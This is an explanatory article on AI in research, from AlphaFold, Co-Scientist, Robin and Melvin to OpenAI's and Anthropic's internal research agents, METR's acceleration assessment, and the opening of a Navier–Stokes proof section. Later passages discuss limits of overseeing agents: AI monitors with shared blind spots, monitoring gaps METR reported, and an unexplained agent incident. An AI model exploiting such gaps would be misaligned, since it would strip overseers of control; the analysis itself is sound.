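Engineers can simulate a new circuit within hours, but a biologist with a new idea about a disease usually has to grow cells, treat them and wait, because no program can predict whether the idea is right. Some AI systems predict the answer to a question the biologist has already specified exactly, while others propose what to investigate or how to investigate it.

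### AlphaFold as an instrument

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function in the body depends heavily on the shape into which the chain folds. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this three-dimensional structure from the amino acid sequence. According to Jedlička, it does in minutes what used to take months or years of laboratory work, and its third version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold also gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), researchers value it partly because these estimates help them judge when to turn to other methods.

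Biologists mostly treat a predicted protein structure as a starting point. Malaria researchers could not determine the structure of a protein that the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito, even with the leading experimental methods. They solved it by combining experiments with an AlphaFold prediction, and vaccine designers can now see which parts of the protein to use. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, recalls that people once scoffed at AI tools for skipping the hard part of structural biology. But knowing how a protein folds did not explain how it works, so biologists still had to figure that out, with a head start. Romero thinks job satisfaction in the field is "way up".

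*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AlphaFold changed whom biologists work with. Zhao and colleagues compared 692 heads of research groups who published work using AlphaFold after 2020 to 2,822 who did not. All had published on protein structures both before and after that year. They expected the adopters to need computer scientists to run the software, but collaboration with computer scientists rose by only 0.48%, and collaboration with other fields did not measurably change. One reason they give is that the software became easier to use. The true effect may be larger, because they found AlphaFold papers by searching titles, abstracts and keywords, so a group that mentioned the program only in its methods section would count as a non-user.

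AlphaFold automates a task that skilled people used to do, but few people call it a colleague. The biologist chooses the protein, decides whether to trust the prediction and works out what it means. AlphaFold's success will also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in the same article that it was trained on decades of published experiments that had cost about $20 billion.

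### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a particular leukemia. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) describes it as a group of agents that all run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions.

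One agent searches the web for relevant papers and writes a first set of hypotheses, partly by staging debates between imaginary experts. A second reviews them as a journal referee would. It quickly discards the obviously flawed ones, then checks the rest against the literature and breaks each into its assumptions to see whether any is false. A third compares hypotheses in pairs and picks the better of each pair. Another rewrites the leading hypotheses, combining two of them or simplifying one so that a laboratory can test it more easily. The last collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

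The pairwise comparisons form a tournament, scored with the Elo system that chess players use. Every hypothesis enters with a rating of 1,200, gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. In the standard version of Elo,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)),

so a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. A chess rating summarizes games that somebody really won. Here the language model decides who won, so a rating of 1,400 means that the model usually prefers this hypothesis to its rivals, which is some way from its being true.

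Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings kept rising the longer Co-Scientist worked on a problem, across 203 research goals. Experts also ranked its answers to 11 problems they had set against those of three ordinary language models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 (1 is best), but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues call the evaluation too small for reliable conclusions, which leaves the laboratory tests as the better evidence.

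### An answer the laboratory already had

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, has worked for more than twenty years on stretches of DNA that lie dormant in bacteria and spread by using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and determines which species the phage can enter. One family of these DNA elements carries genes for building heads but none for building tails. Penadés wanted to know how this family had still spread to many bacterial species.

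His group and the group of Tiago Costa, a structural biologist at Imperial, found the answer by experiment, and He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) published it in *Cell*. The heads leave the bacterium without tails and attach to loose tails from other phages, including phages that infect other species. Each new kind of tail lets the DNA enter a new kind of host.

Before publication, the two groups gave Co-Scientist the question without the answer. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa explains that his laboratory had first tried the system on an open problem, how bacteria begin to pass DNA directly to one another. It returned five hypotheses that would have taken many months to test. Penadés then suggested a question they had already settled, so that they could check the answer immediately. Two days later, Co-Scientist returned a ranked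 list of explanations, with the correct one first: the heads interact with tails from different phages. Penadés's first thought was that someone had got into his computer, and he wrote to Google to check.

Co-Scientist's answer was incomplete. In the interview, Penadés says it gave "just the final picture", without the steps by which the heads leave the cell and find their tails. It did suggest studying the two proteins that join head to tail. The laboratory's genetic work had already identified these as the proteins that determine which tails fit.

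### Hints in the earlier papers

An obvious objection is that much of the answer had already been published, some of it by the same researchers. *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe* (Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio et al., 2018), a paper from Penadés's group, had reported that such elements are widespread in bacteria and travel in phage-like particles. *Hijacking the Hijackers* had also reported that related elements pass between genera in particles made of phage proteins. According to the blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, the laboratory already knew that the tails came from phages, and Penadés says biologists had known for years that phages produce spare tails and that the tail determines the host. Given these facts, the only remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from the phages of a different species. The people who wrote the question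 also knew which background mattered, and their choice of what to include may have hinted at the answer.

Penadés doesn't dispute most of this. He told Quanta Magazine that the AI had in effect collected puzzle pieces from other people's discoveries and worked out where the next one went, and he and Costa came to think of it as a very powerful search engine. But he replies that the specialists had the same pieces and missed the connection for years. They had assumed that whatever a bacterium releases after infection is a complete particle that can infect other cells, so they never looked for heads without tails. The researchers also gave the same public background to seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none suggested the connection between heads and tails. The comparison is a little unfair, since those systems answered in minutes and Co-Scientist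 computed for days, but it makes it unlikely that the question revealed the answer.

The hints therefore make the idea less original, but it was still not routine, since the most competent specialists in the world had failed to think of it. The idea was not decisive, though, because the laboratory already had the result, and Co-Scientist contributed nothing to the discovery reported in the *Cell* paper.

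A better test may come from the ideas lower on the list. Quanta Magazine says the answer came among "not very good ideas", but the blog post quotes Penadés saying that the other four ideas all made sense and that his group had never thought of one of them. In the interview he mentions a suggestion that the DNA might also spread by direct transfer between cells, which his laboratory had begun to investigate. If that turns out to be right, a discovery will have depended on an idea from Co-Scientist. The microbial ecologist who wrote the blog post adds that the proposals seem more like research directions than hypotheses. A suggestion to look at direct transfer is much harder to disprove than a claim that particular heads use tails from a particular phage.

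### Drugs for leukemia and a scarred liver

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might work against cancers other than those they were developed for. Oncologists chose five of its 30 best candidates for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukemia cells in the laboratory. The most potent, the melanoma drug binimetinib, did so at a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four cell lines. However, doctors had already tried binimetinib, with limited success, in patients whose leukemia had returned or resisted treatment, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it to patients earlier.

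Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts picked three from the ranked list, and one, KIRA6, slowed the growth of leukemia cells. The table gives the concentration that halved the growth of each cell type, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| Leukemia, KG-1a | 10 |
| Leukemia, NOMO-1 | 144 |
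| Non-cancerous comparison cells | 180 |
| Leukemia, HL-60 | 870 |
| Leukemia, MOLM-13 | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the comparison cells, but the other results in the table are less encouraging. A dose strong enough for HL-60 or MOLM-13 would have harmed the healthy cells first, and for NOMO-1 there is almost no gap. They infer that the drug may work best on the most primitive, stem-like leukemia cells. This is possible, but the inference rests on one cell line.

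Both the system and the experts had approved all eight drugs, but four of them failed in the lab. The lab work also revealed a pattern across cell types that nobody had predicted.

The leukemia tests had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the oncologists would have chosen as well from the 2,300 drugs without Co-Scientist. A smaller project on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, had a comparison group. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two drugs based on his own reading and experience, and three others came from Co-Scientist's proposals. In lab-grown human liver tissue, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced the scarring, one of them a cancer drug already on the market. The result is striking, but only five drugs were tested. If two of them were going to work whoever had picked them, both would be in Co-Scientist's group by chance three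 times out of ten.

### Robin and an eye disease

Co-Scientist stops after making its proposals, but Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyzes experimental results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb (2026) describes the team's use of the system on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. Robin read the literature, chose an experimental strategy for finding treatments and proposed existing drugs to try. People did the laboratory work. Robin then analyzed the data and proposed follow-up experiments, which people also carried out.

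The published results, also in *Nature* in May 2026, include two candidates, ripasudil and KL001, that both did well in cells in a dish. FutureHouse reports that Robin read several hundred papers in about 30 minutes, and estimates that a person would have needed 294 hours. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions as Robin's analysis agent from the same raw data. This is a useful check on Robin, but it also means that the team did that part of the work twice.

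Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, call Robin the first multi-agent system for biology to join all of these steps in one continuous process. But the much earlier Robot Scientist, described in *The more you automate, the less you see*, a critical review of automated research, generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself with laboratory robots. Robin covers a far wider range of biology but relies on people to do the lab work. The same review lists Robin among systems that generate hypotheses, but not among those that also write whole papers.

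The two drugs also differ in novelty. Jedlička describes KL001 as the novel candidate and ripasudil as a repurposed one. Doctors in Japan already prescribe ripasudil for glaucoma, so Robin proposed using an eye drug for a different eye disease, a much smaller step than finding a new mechanism. This has advantages for patients, since a drug already in use has a known safety record, but it makes it harder to argue that ophthalmologists would not have had the same idea. Both drugs still need animal studies and clinical trials.

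### "But we didn't"

Claims that people would have made a discovery without AI are usually impossible to check. Melvin, a program that designs quantum physics experiments, offers a rare chance because people had tried first. In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student at the University of Vienna, wanted to observe a particular quantum state, which required finding the right arrangement of lenses, crystals and mirrors to send a laser beam through. He and his fellow students had spent months at the blackboard without success. Krenn had recently read about an IBM program that invented recipes by combining ingredients, and he wrote Melvin to do the same with laboratory equipment. He left it running overnight, and in the morning it had a design.

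Anton Zeilinger, his adviser and later a Nobel laureate, liked it at once. The design was asymmetric although the state they wanted was symmetric, and Zeilinger thought the students had missed it because they were looking for symmetry. The group needed four more years to make the experiment work. Robert Fickler, who worked on it, thinks Melvin contributed speed more than insight. "I felt we could have come up with it as well," he told Quanta Magazine. "But we didn't."

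Fickler may well be right that the students could have found the design themselves. A physicist could understand it, since Zeilinger saw its merit as soon as he read it, and months of failure don't prove that another month would have failed too. But they might also never have found it, because they expected symmetry, and more time at the blackboard might only have strengthened that expectation. Penadés's group was held back in the same way by its assumption about complete particles, and Costa says that their thinking had become "formatted". The group eventually escaped through experiments that contradicted the assumption. We therefore know that the students had not found their answer by the time Melvin did, and that Penadés's group found its answer without Co-Scientist, some years later than it might have.

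Melvin also shows that a decisive idea may not require understanding. It was not a language model and understood nothing about why the state was interesting, but it combined components without sharing the students' expectations, and that was enough. Fickler's colleagues mostly went back to the blackboard afterwards, which they would hardly have done if a new member of the group had just solved their hardest problem. A program can evidently supply the idea on which a result depends while everyone who uses it still regards it as a tool.

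### Whether ideas are scarce

Google DeepMind (2026) described the search for the right idea as a significant bottleneck in science when it announced the *Nature* paper in May. By July, its researchers argued in *Conjecture Machines* that scientists have plenty of ideas, that agents make ideas even easier to produce, and that testing now holds research back. Both claims can be true of different problems. The search for a leukemia drug started from a known list, so any name on it could serve as a hypothesis and the difficulty was choosing among them. Researchers had no such list of possible explanations for how Penadés's DNA elements spread.

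When a laboratory has many hypotheses, the order in which it tests them matters more than how many it has. Suppose it has five explanations, one of them right, and each takes six months to test. Testing them in random order would take 18 months on average to reach the right one, while starting with the right one would take six. A sixth explanation only adds work unless the first five are all wrong. Co-Scientist ranked the right answer first for Penadés, but one success is little evidence of how often it does so, and its ratings are all judgments by the same model.

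People made the final choices in all of these projects, but from a list that the system had drawn up. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) distinguish doing research from having the authority to decide what follows from it. They warn that whoever controls which options are presented can shape a decision without any right to make it. The oncologists who chose five leukemia drugs had formal authority over the choice, but they saw only 30 of the 2,300 drugs. Checking the list would have meant repeating the search, and even reading what is on it takes expertise. Vivek Natarajan, who helped lead the Co-Scientist project, says that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole proposal.

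In these examples, people chose the question before the AI began work. Penadés told Quanta Magazine that asking the question is "the most valuable thing", and he does not know whether a machine can ask a very good one. Krenn has made some progress on this by training an AI on millions of papers and having it suggest personalized research projects to more than 100 scientists. They rated most of the suggestions 1 out of 5, but about a quarter received a 4 or a 5, and Krenn doubts that he could produce so many interesting ideas himself. Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist in Leipzig, refused to take part. She told him that generating ideas faster would solve none of science's problems and would make science less diverse. A high rating also takes little effort to give, and the scientists did not have to spend a year on the projects they rated.

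The skill most at risk from these systems is the judgment needed to choose among their proposals. *Conjecture Machines* suggests periods of training in which science students work without agents, just as mathematics students still prove known theorems by hand. Penadés and Costa have given their students and postdocs a different exercise, reviewing the questions the AI generates.

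## Research agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Penadés and Costa consulted an AI system a few times, whereas researchers at OpenAI hand work to agents all day. The work is AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments on models and interpreting the results. OpenAI has published estimates of how often the agents finish it. Anthropic let METR study how much Anthropic's agents speed up the same kind of work, but removed much of the evidence from the version METR published.

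### How OpenAI counts a finished task

In September 2026 OpenAI said it measures coding agents' success by having an AI classifier review records of researchers' sessions with the agents and judge whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or maintain its computing systems.

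OpenAI reported in November that in October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change such a figure a lot. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks and the classifier can't tell how 30 of them turned out. If 32 of the other 70 succeeded, the published rate is 46%. The true rate could be as low as 32%, if all the unclear tasks failed, or as high as 62%, if they all succeeded. The unclear tasks probably failed more often than not, because researchers tend to use code that works, which leaves a trace.

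The unaided rates also exclude tasks that succeeded because somebody stepped in. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that share held in March, and both sets of figures use the same definition of success, the 13% of long tasks that agents finished alone were fewer than half of the successes, so more than 26% succeeded overall. People's corrections may have doubled the number of tasks of this length that agents completed.

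In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. Without that direction, agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person half a day or more. The label is defensible because human interns need direction too, but it describes a junior member of a team rather than a replacement for the team.

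### Monitoring is easier than building

The rates behind the average differ widely between kinds of work. In this table, the rates for technical questions and for training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the November figures. The other rates come directly from OpenAI.

| Task | Completed unaided |
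|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader groups between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

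Monitoring is probably easy because an agent can usually tell that a training run is going wrong from numbers such as an error rate that stops falling. Code for serving models has to be fast as well as correct, and has to fit systems that only the company's own engineers know. In METR's first programmer trial, AI was also weak where a project depended on knowledge nobody had written down.

Agents do little of the decision-making. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text in August. Share of text is a poor measure of influence, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence. But OpenAI says that people set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system or release it.

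The differences between tasks create a problem for the headline figures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that part of the rise may come from a change in what researchers delegate. In principle, such a change could account for all of it. Suppose agents finish 80% of monitoring jobs and 20% of coding jobs, and never get any better at either. If 5 of every 100 delegated tasks are monitoring, the overall rate is

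0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

Researchers then notice that agents are good at monitoring and hand over more of it, until it makes up 43 of every 100 tasks. The overall rate is now

0.43 × 80% + 0.57 × 20% ≈ 46%.

The rate has doubled even though the agents have not improved. It is sensible to give agents the work they do well, but a similar shift in the work people give them can inflate the speed gains in METR's survey of technical workers.

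Delegation can also lower the rate. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, and if the tasks within each time band also became harder, 46% understates the improvement. OpenAI could settle the matter by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks. In the example above, the result would be 23% again. The real figure seems unlikely to fall that far, given how much agents improved on METR's tests in the same months, but the size of the correction is unknown.

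### Eight workdays of agents for one of a person

OpenAI measures its agents' activity in agent-workdays of eight running hours each. Until June 2026 its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Infobae reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day for October, eleven times as many as in May. If researchers work five days out of seven, that comes to about eight agent-workdays for each human workday.

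At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the cost rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen.

Running time measures input, and an agent that watches a quiet training run overnight adds a full workday to the total while contributing very little. The measures of output are more mixed. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that in the November data, lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled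 off.

Kwa's argument about Anthropic helps to interpret this. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, the bottleneck formula also limits how much code a researcher can use, however fast she produces it. She could use eight times as much only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of her time beforehand. Otherwise, she must be producing code that she would not have bothered to write by hand. The flat number of experiments suggests that researchers are producing a good deal of such code, although better tests or tools may still improve the experiments they run.

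OpenAI does not expect research to speed up as fast as these counts are rising. In its September account, it says that the tasks agents are worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit overall progress, as in the bottleneck formula. It also says that a shortage of computing power may come to matter more.

### What researchers would trade

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what their teams would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of the team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

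The headcount answer implies an estimate of how productive the agents are. If a team of ten without them would do as well as a team of six with them, and output is proportional to headcount, the agents multiply each person's output by 10/6, or about 1.7. The multiplier is smaller if each additional person adds less than the last. For example, it is √(10/6), or about 1.3, if output is the square root of total effort. These values are close to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work that technical workers reported to METR. They are far below the twelvefold gain that The Indian Express reports from Anthropic, based on interviews and informal Slack polls. Anthropic staff had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, with the previous model.

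The trade was hypothetical and covered only three months. In that time, a team that gave up four people would lose their labor but hardly notice the loss of what they would have learned and taught others over several years.

OpenAI also asked 28 researchers to choose between its newest internal model and the help of a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. All but one chose the newest model. Quantity must be part of the reason, since a human engineer works one shift on one or two problems, while the model can work on sixteen at once through the night. The result shows that researchers value a large supply of competent labor, which is as consistent with agents being excellent tools as with their being colleagues. Surveys like these also deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample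 size, framing and coarse questions.

There is firmer evidence of dependence in how OpenAI researchers get technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and the questions apparently did not move to another channel staffed by people. Researchers now get this help from agents, probably faster. But office hours also taught the helpers which problems kept coming back, and introduced new staff to the people who understood each system. If the agents became unavailable, the teams could restart office hours within a week, but researchers would need longer to get back into the habit of asking and to learn whom to ask.

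### Who had the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's November account also covers where the central ideas behind its two latest flagship models came from, which could not be determined from METR's programmer trials. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pre-training credited people with every idea they considered central. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Models had helped implement those ideas.

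Some pre-training researchers gave a different answer for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. They had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes how a finished model responds to users, still credited people with all the ideas they named for either model.

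The modification Codex suggested is a good test of what counts as a decisive idea. By the researcher's own account, the result depended on it, but it is harder to say whether a competent specialist would have routinely suggested the same thing. If Codex proposed a smaller step size for the training algorithm, any colleague might have done the same within a day. If it recognized that the method failed because two parts of the model were learning at different speeds, a human colleague who made the same suggestion would have earned a share of the credit. OpenAI is unlikely to disclose which it was, because the information would be useful to its competitors.

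The answers also rely on people's memories of long conversations, and METR's developers misremembered whether AI had made them faster. Researchers have some reason to claim credit for themselves, and those who are enthusiastic about agents have some reason to credit the AI. The conversations with Codex exist as text, so OpenAI could ask specialists from other teams to read them with the speakers' names removed and mark where the key step appeared. Until somebody does, the answers support only the conclusion that AI contributed to ideas in one area of one model and that people in that area noticed.

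Researchers mostly thought they were still better than agents at picking promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but had no confidence that the advantage would last.

### Judging work that has no score

According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said that agents still lack what the company calls research taste, roughly the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and that they produce low-quality work, or "AI slop". TechRadar adds that the agents struggle to plan experiments. These reports fit the models' poor results in METR's and Epoch AI's tests of open-ended work.

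Weak judgment matters less when a program can score the results, because an agent can then try a method, look at the score and try another. Suppose a poor judge of ideas picks ones that work 5% of the time and an expert picks ones that work 50% of the time. If the expert tests one idea and the poor judge tests fifty, the expert succeeds half the time, and the poor judge finds at least one working method with probability

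1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

When agents have a reliable score and cheap trials, persistence can therefore replace judgment, much as it did for the agents that redesigned processors. Persistence is of little use in choosing which idea to include in a flagship training run, because such a run may cost so much that a company can afford only a few a year. This is probably why people at OpenAI make that choice themselves.

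### What METR found at Anthropic and what Anthropic removed

METR instead measured how fast the models themselves were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, using an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. They compared how steeply the index rose before and after that date, and included models that Anthropic had not released.

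The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

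METR thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On one reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that the company's training runs did not simply grow faster than before. But it calls the split between AI and other causes very uncertain, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

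The comparable figures from OpenAI are much lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the same kind of index. That is about 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. Grendel1209 argues that this should lower confidence in METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's agents are not far behind Anthropic's and ought to produce a similar speed-up. The argument has some force, but Epoch AI's period already includes most of the past year's progress, so the comparison understates the speed-up.

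Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that contributions without human involvement are still the exception. Infobae reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is roughly level 4 on Epoch AI's five-point scale. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without any supervision. An Anthropic research group would therefore stop fairly soon without people but only slow down without Claude, which is closer to extension than to automation. METR saw signs that AI contributions without human involvement would soon play a larger role.

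Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on it. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is unfortunate because METR's most alarming conclusion is that it found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. METR adds that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, a process outsiders cannot repeat.

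ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gives two reasons for the cuts. He says that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. The second reason has some merit, since a description of which techniques had worked would help any developer who read it. But it would justify withholding almost any evidence of fast progress, including the evidence the public most needs. Anthropic was also about to sell shares. METR's independence is somewhat reassuring. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also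 reports that members of METR's team disagreed about some of the findings.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company that measures its own acceleration also decides when the warning applies, and METR could question Anthropic's decision only because Anthropic had let it see the data.

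### Who reads the agents' work

At eight agent-workdays per human workday, an OpenAI researcher who spends two hours a day on review has to cover 64 hours of agent activity, or 32 hours of activity per hour of review. She can't read it all, so she reads the summaries, looks at the results that seem important, and decides what to do next. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and Infobae reports that researchers review the work closely before scaling it up.

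Researchers who review only the important results can miss good ideas. Suppose agents test 100 changes to a training method. Two of them really help, and five others score higher only because of a mistake, such as test questions slipping into the training data. A researcher who reviews the seven best scores can probably find those five errors by reading carefully, because she has only seven results to check. But she can't find a mistake that made a good idea look bad, because that result never reaches her list. More agents produce more results of every kind, so both her list and the number of good ideas she never sees will grow.

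Both companies rely partly on AI systems to monitor their agents and flag sessions for people to review, so this oversight depends on how well the monitoring works. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behavior) on its latest models for two weeks after an incident involving its agents. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

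An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent it reviews may also miss the mistakes that model tends to make. Similar blind spots could affect OpenAI's success rates, because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. People could catch this by checking a sample of the classifier's verdicts by hand, as long as the sample included tasks it approved as well as those it doubted.

Human effort at OpenAI is already shifting towards supervision, broadly defined. The workweeks staff recorded on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area. The increase came from both new staff and researchers who moved from other areas, and OpenAI says it sped up after the July incident. The bottleneck formula would predict this kind of shift, since people spend more of their time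 on work that agents cannot yet do, or cannot yet do unsupervised.

More staff may not be enough if the agents' hours keep multiplying. At about the same time as the September figures, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on the dangers of faster progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A slowdown would give reviewers time to catch up with the agents' work, but a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its competitors.

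## The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete to solve famous mathematical problems. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, after its staff heard a rumor that Anthropic had already solved it. Two mathematicians who had spent a year on related problems then asked whether their unpublished drafts had helped OpenAI. The dispute is over credit for the proof, not its correctness.

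### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century and apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For a fluid that cannot be squeezed into a smaller volume, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, where u is the velocity at each point. The right side gives the causes of that acceleration: pressure differences (p), friction within the fluid (ν is its viscosity), and an outside force such as stirring (f). The term (u · ∇)u causes the difficulty because it makes the motion feed back on itself, so small swirls can grow stronger. Friction tends to smooth them out.

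If such a fluid fills three-dimensional space and starts out moving smoothly, either it stays smooth forever or its speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations no longer described the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that mathematicians settled the two-dimensional case decades ago. In three dimensions, the main quantity they can control is the fluid's total energy, and a fluid with limited energy could still concentrate into ever smaller and faster whirls.

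The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and proving any one of them wins the prize. A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth forever. C and D say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, in which a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force and with finite energy throughout, can reach a singularity.

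A simpler equation shows why allowing a force isn't cheating. Let a speed u change at the rate u² + f, where f is the force and u² represents the motion's effect on itself. We can pick a speed that becomes infinite at time 1 and work out the force it needs. The speed 2/(1 − t) needs f = −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite at time 1. The speed 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t) becomes infinite at the same moment but needs only f = −3 − (1 − t)², which rises smoothly from −4 at time 0 to −3 at time 1. This force stays finite because the infinite parts of u² and the rate of change of u cancel. OpenAI's proof achieves a cancellation of this kind in a real fluid equation that includes pressure and viscosity. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, shrinking as it speeds up so that its energy stays finite.

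### An approach from Madrid

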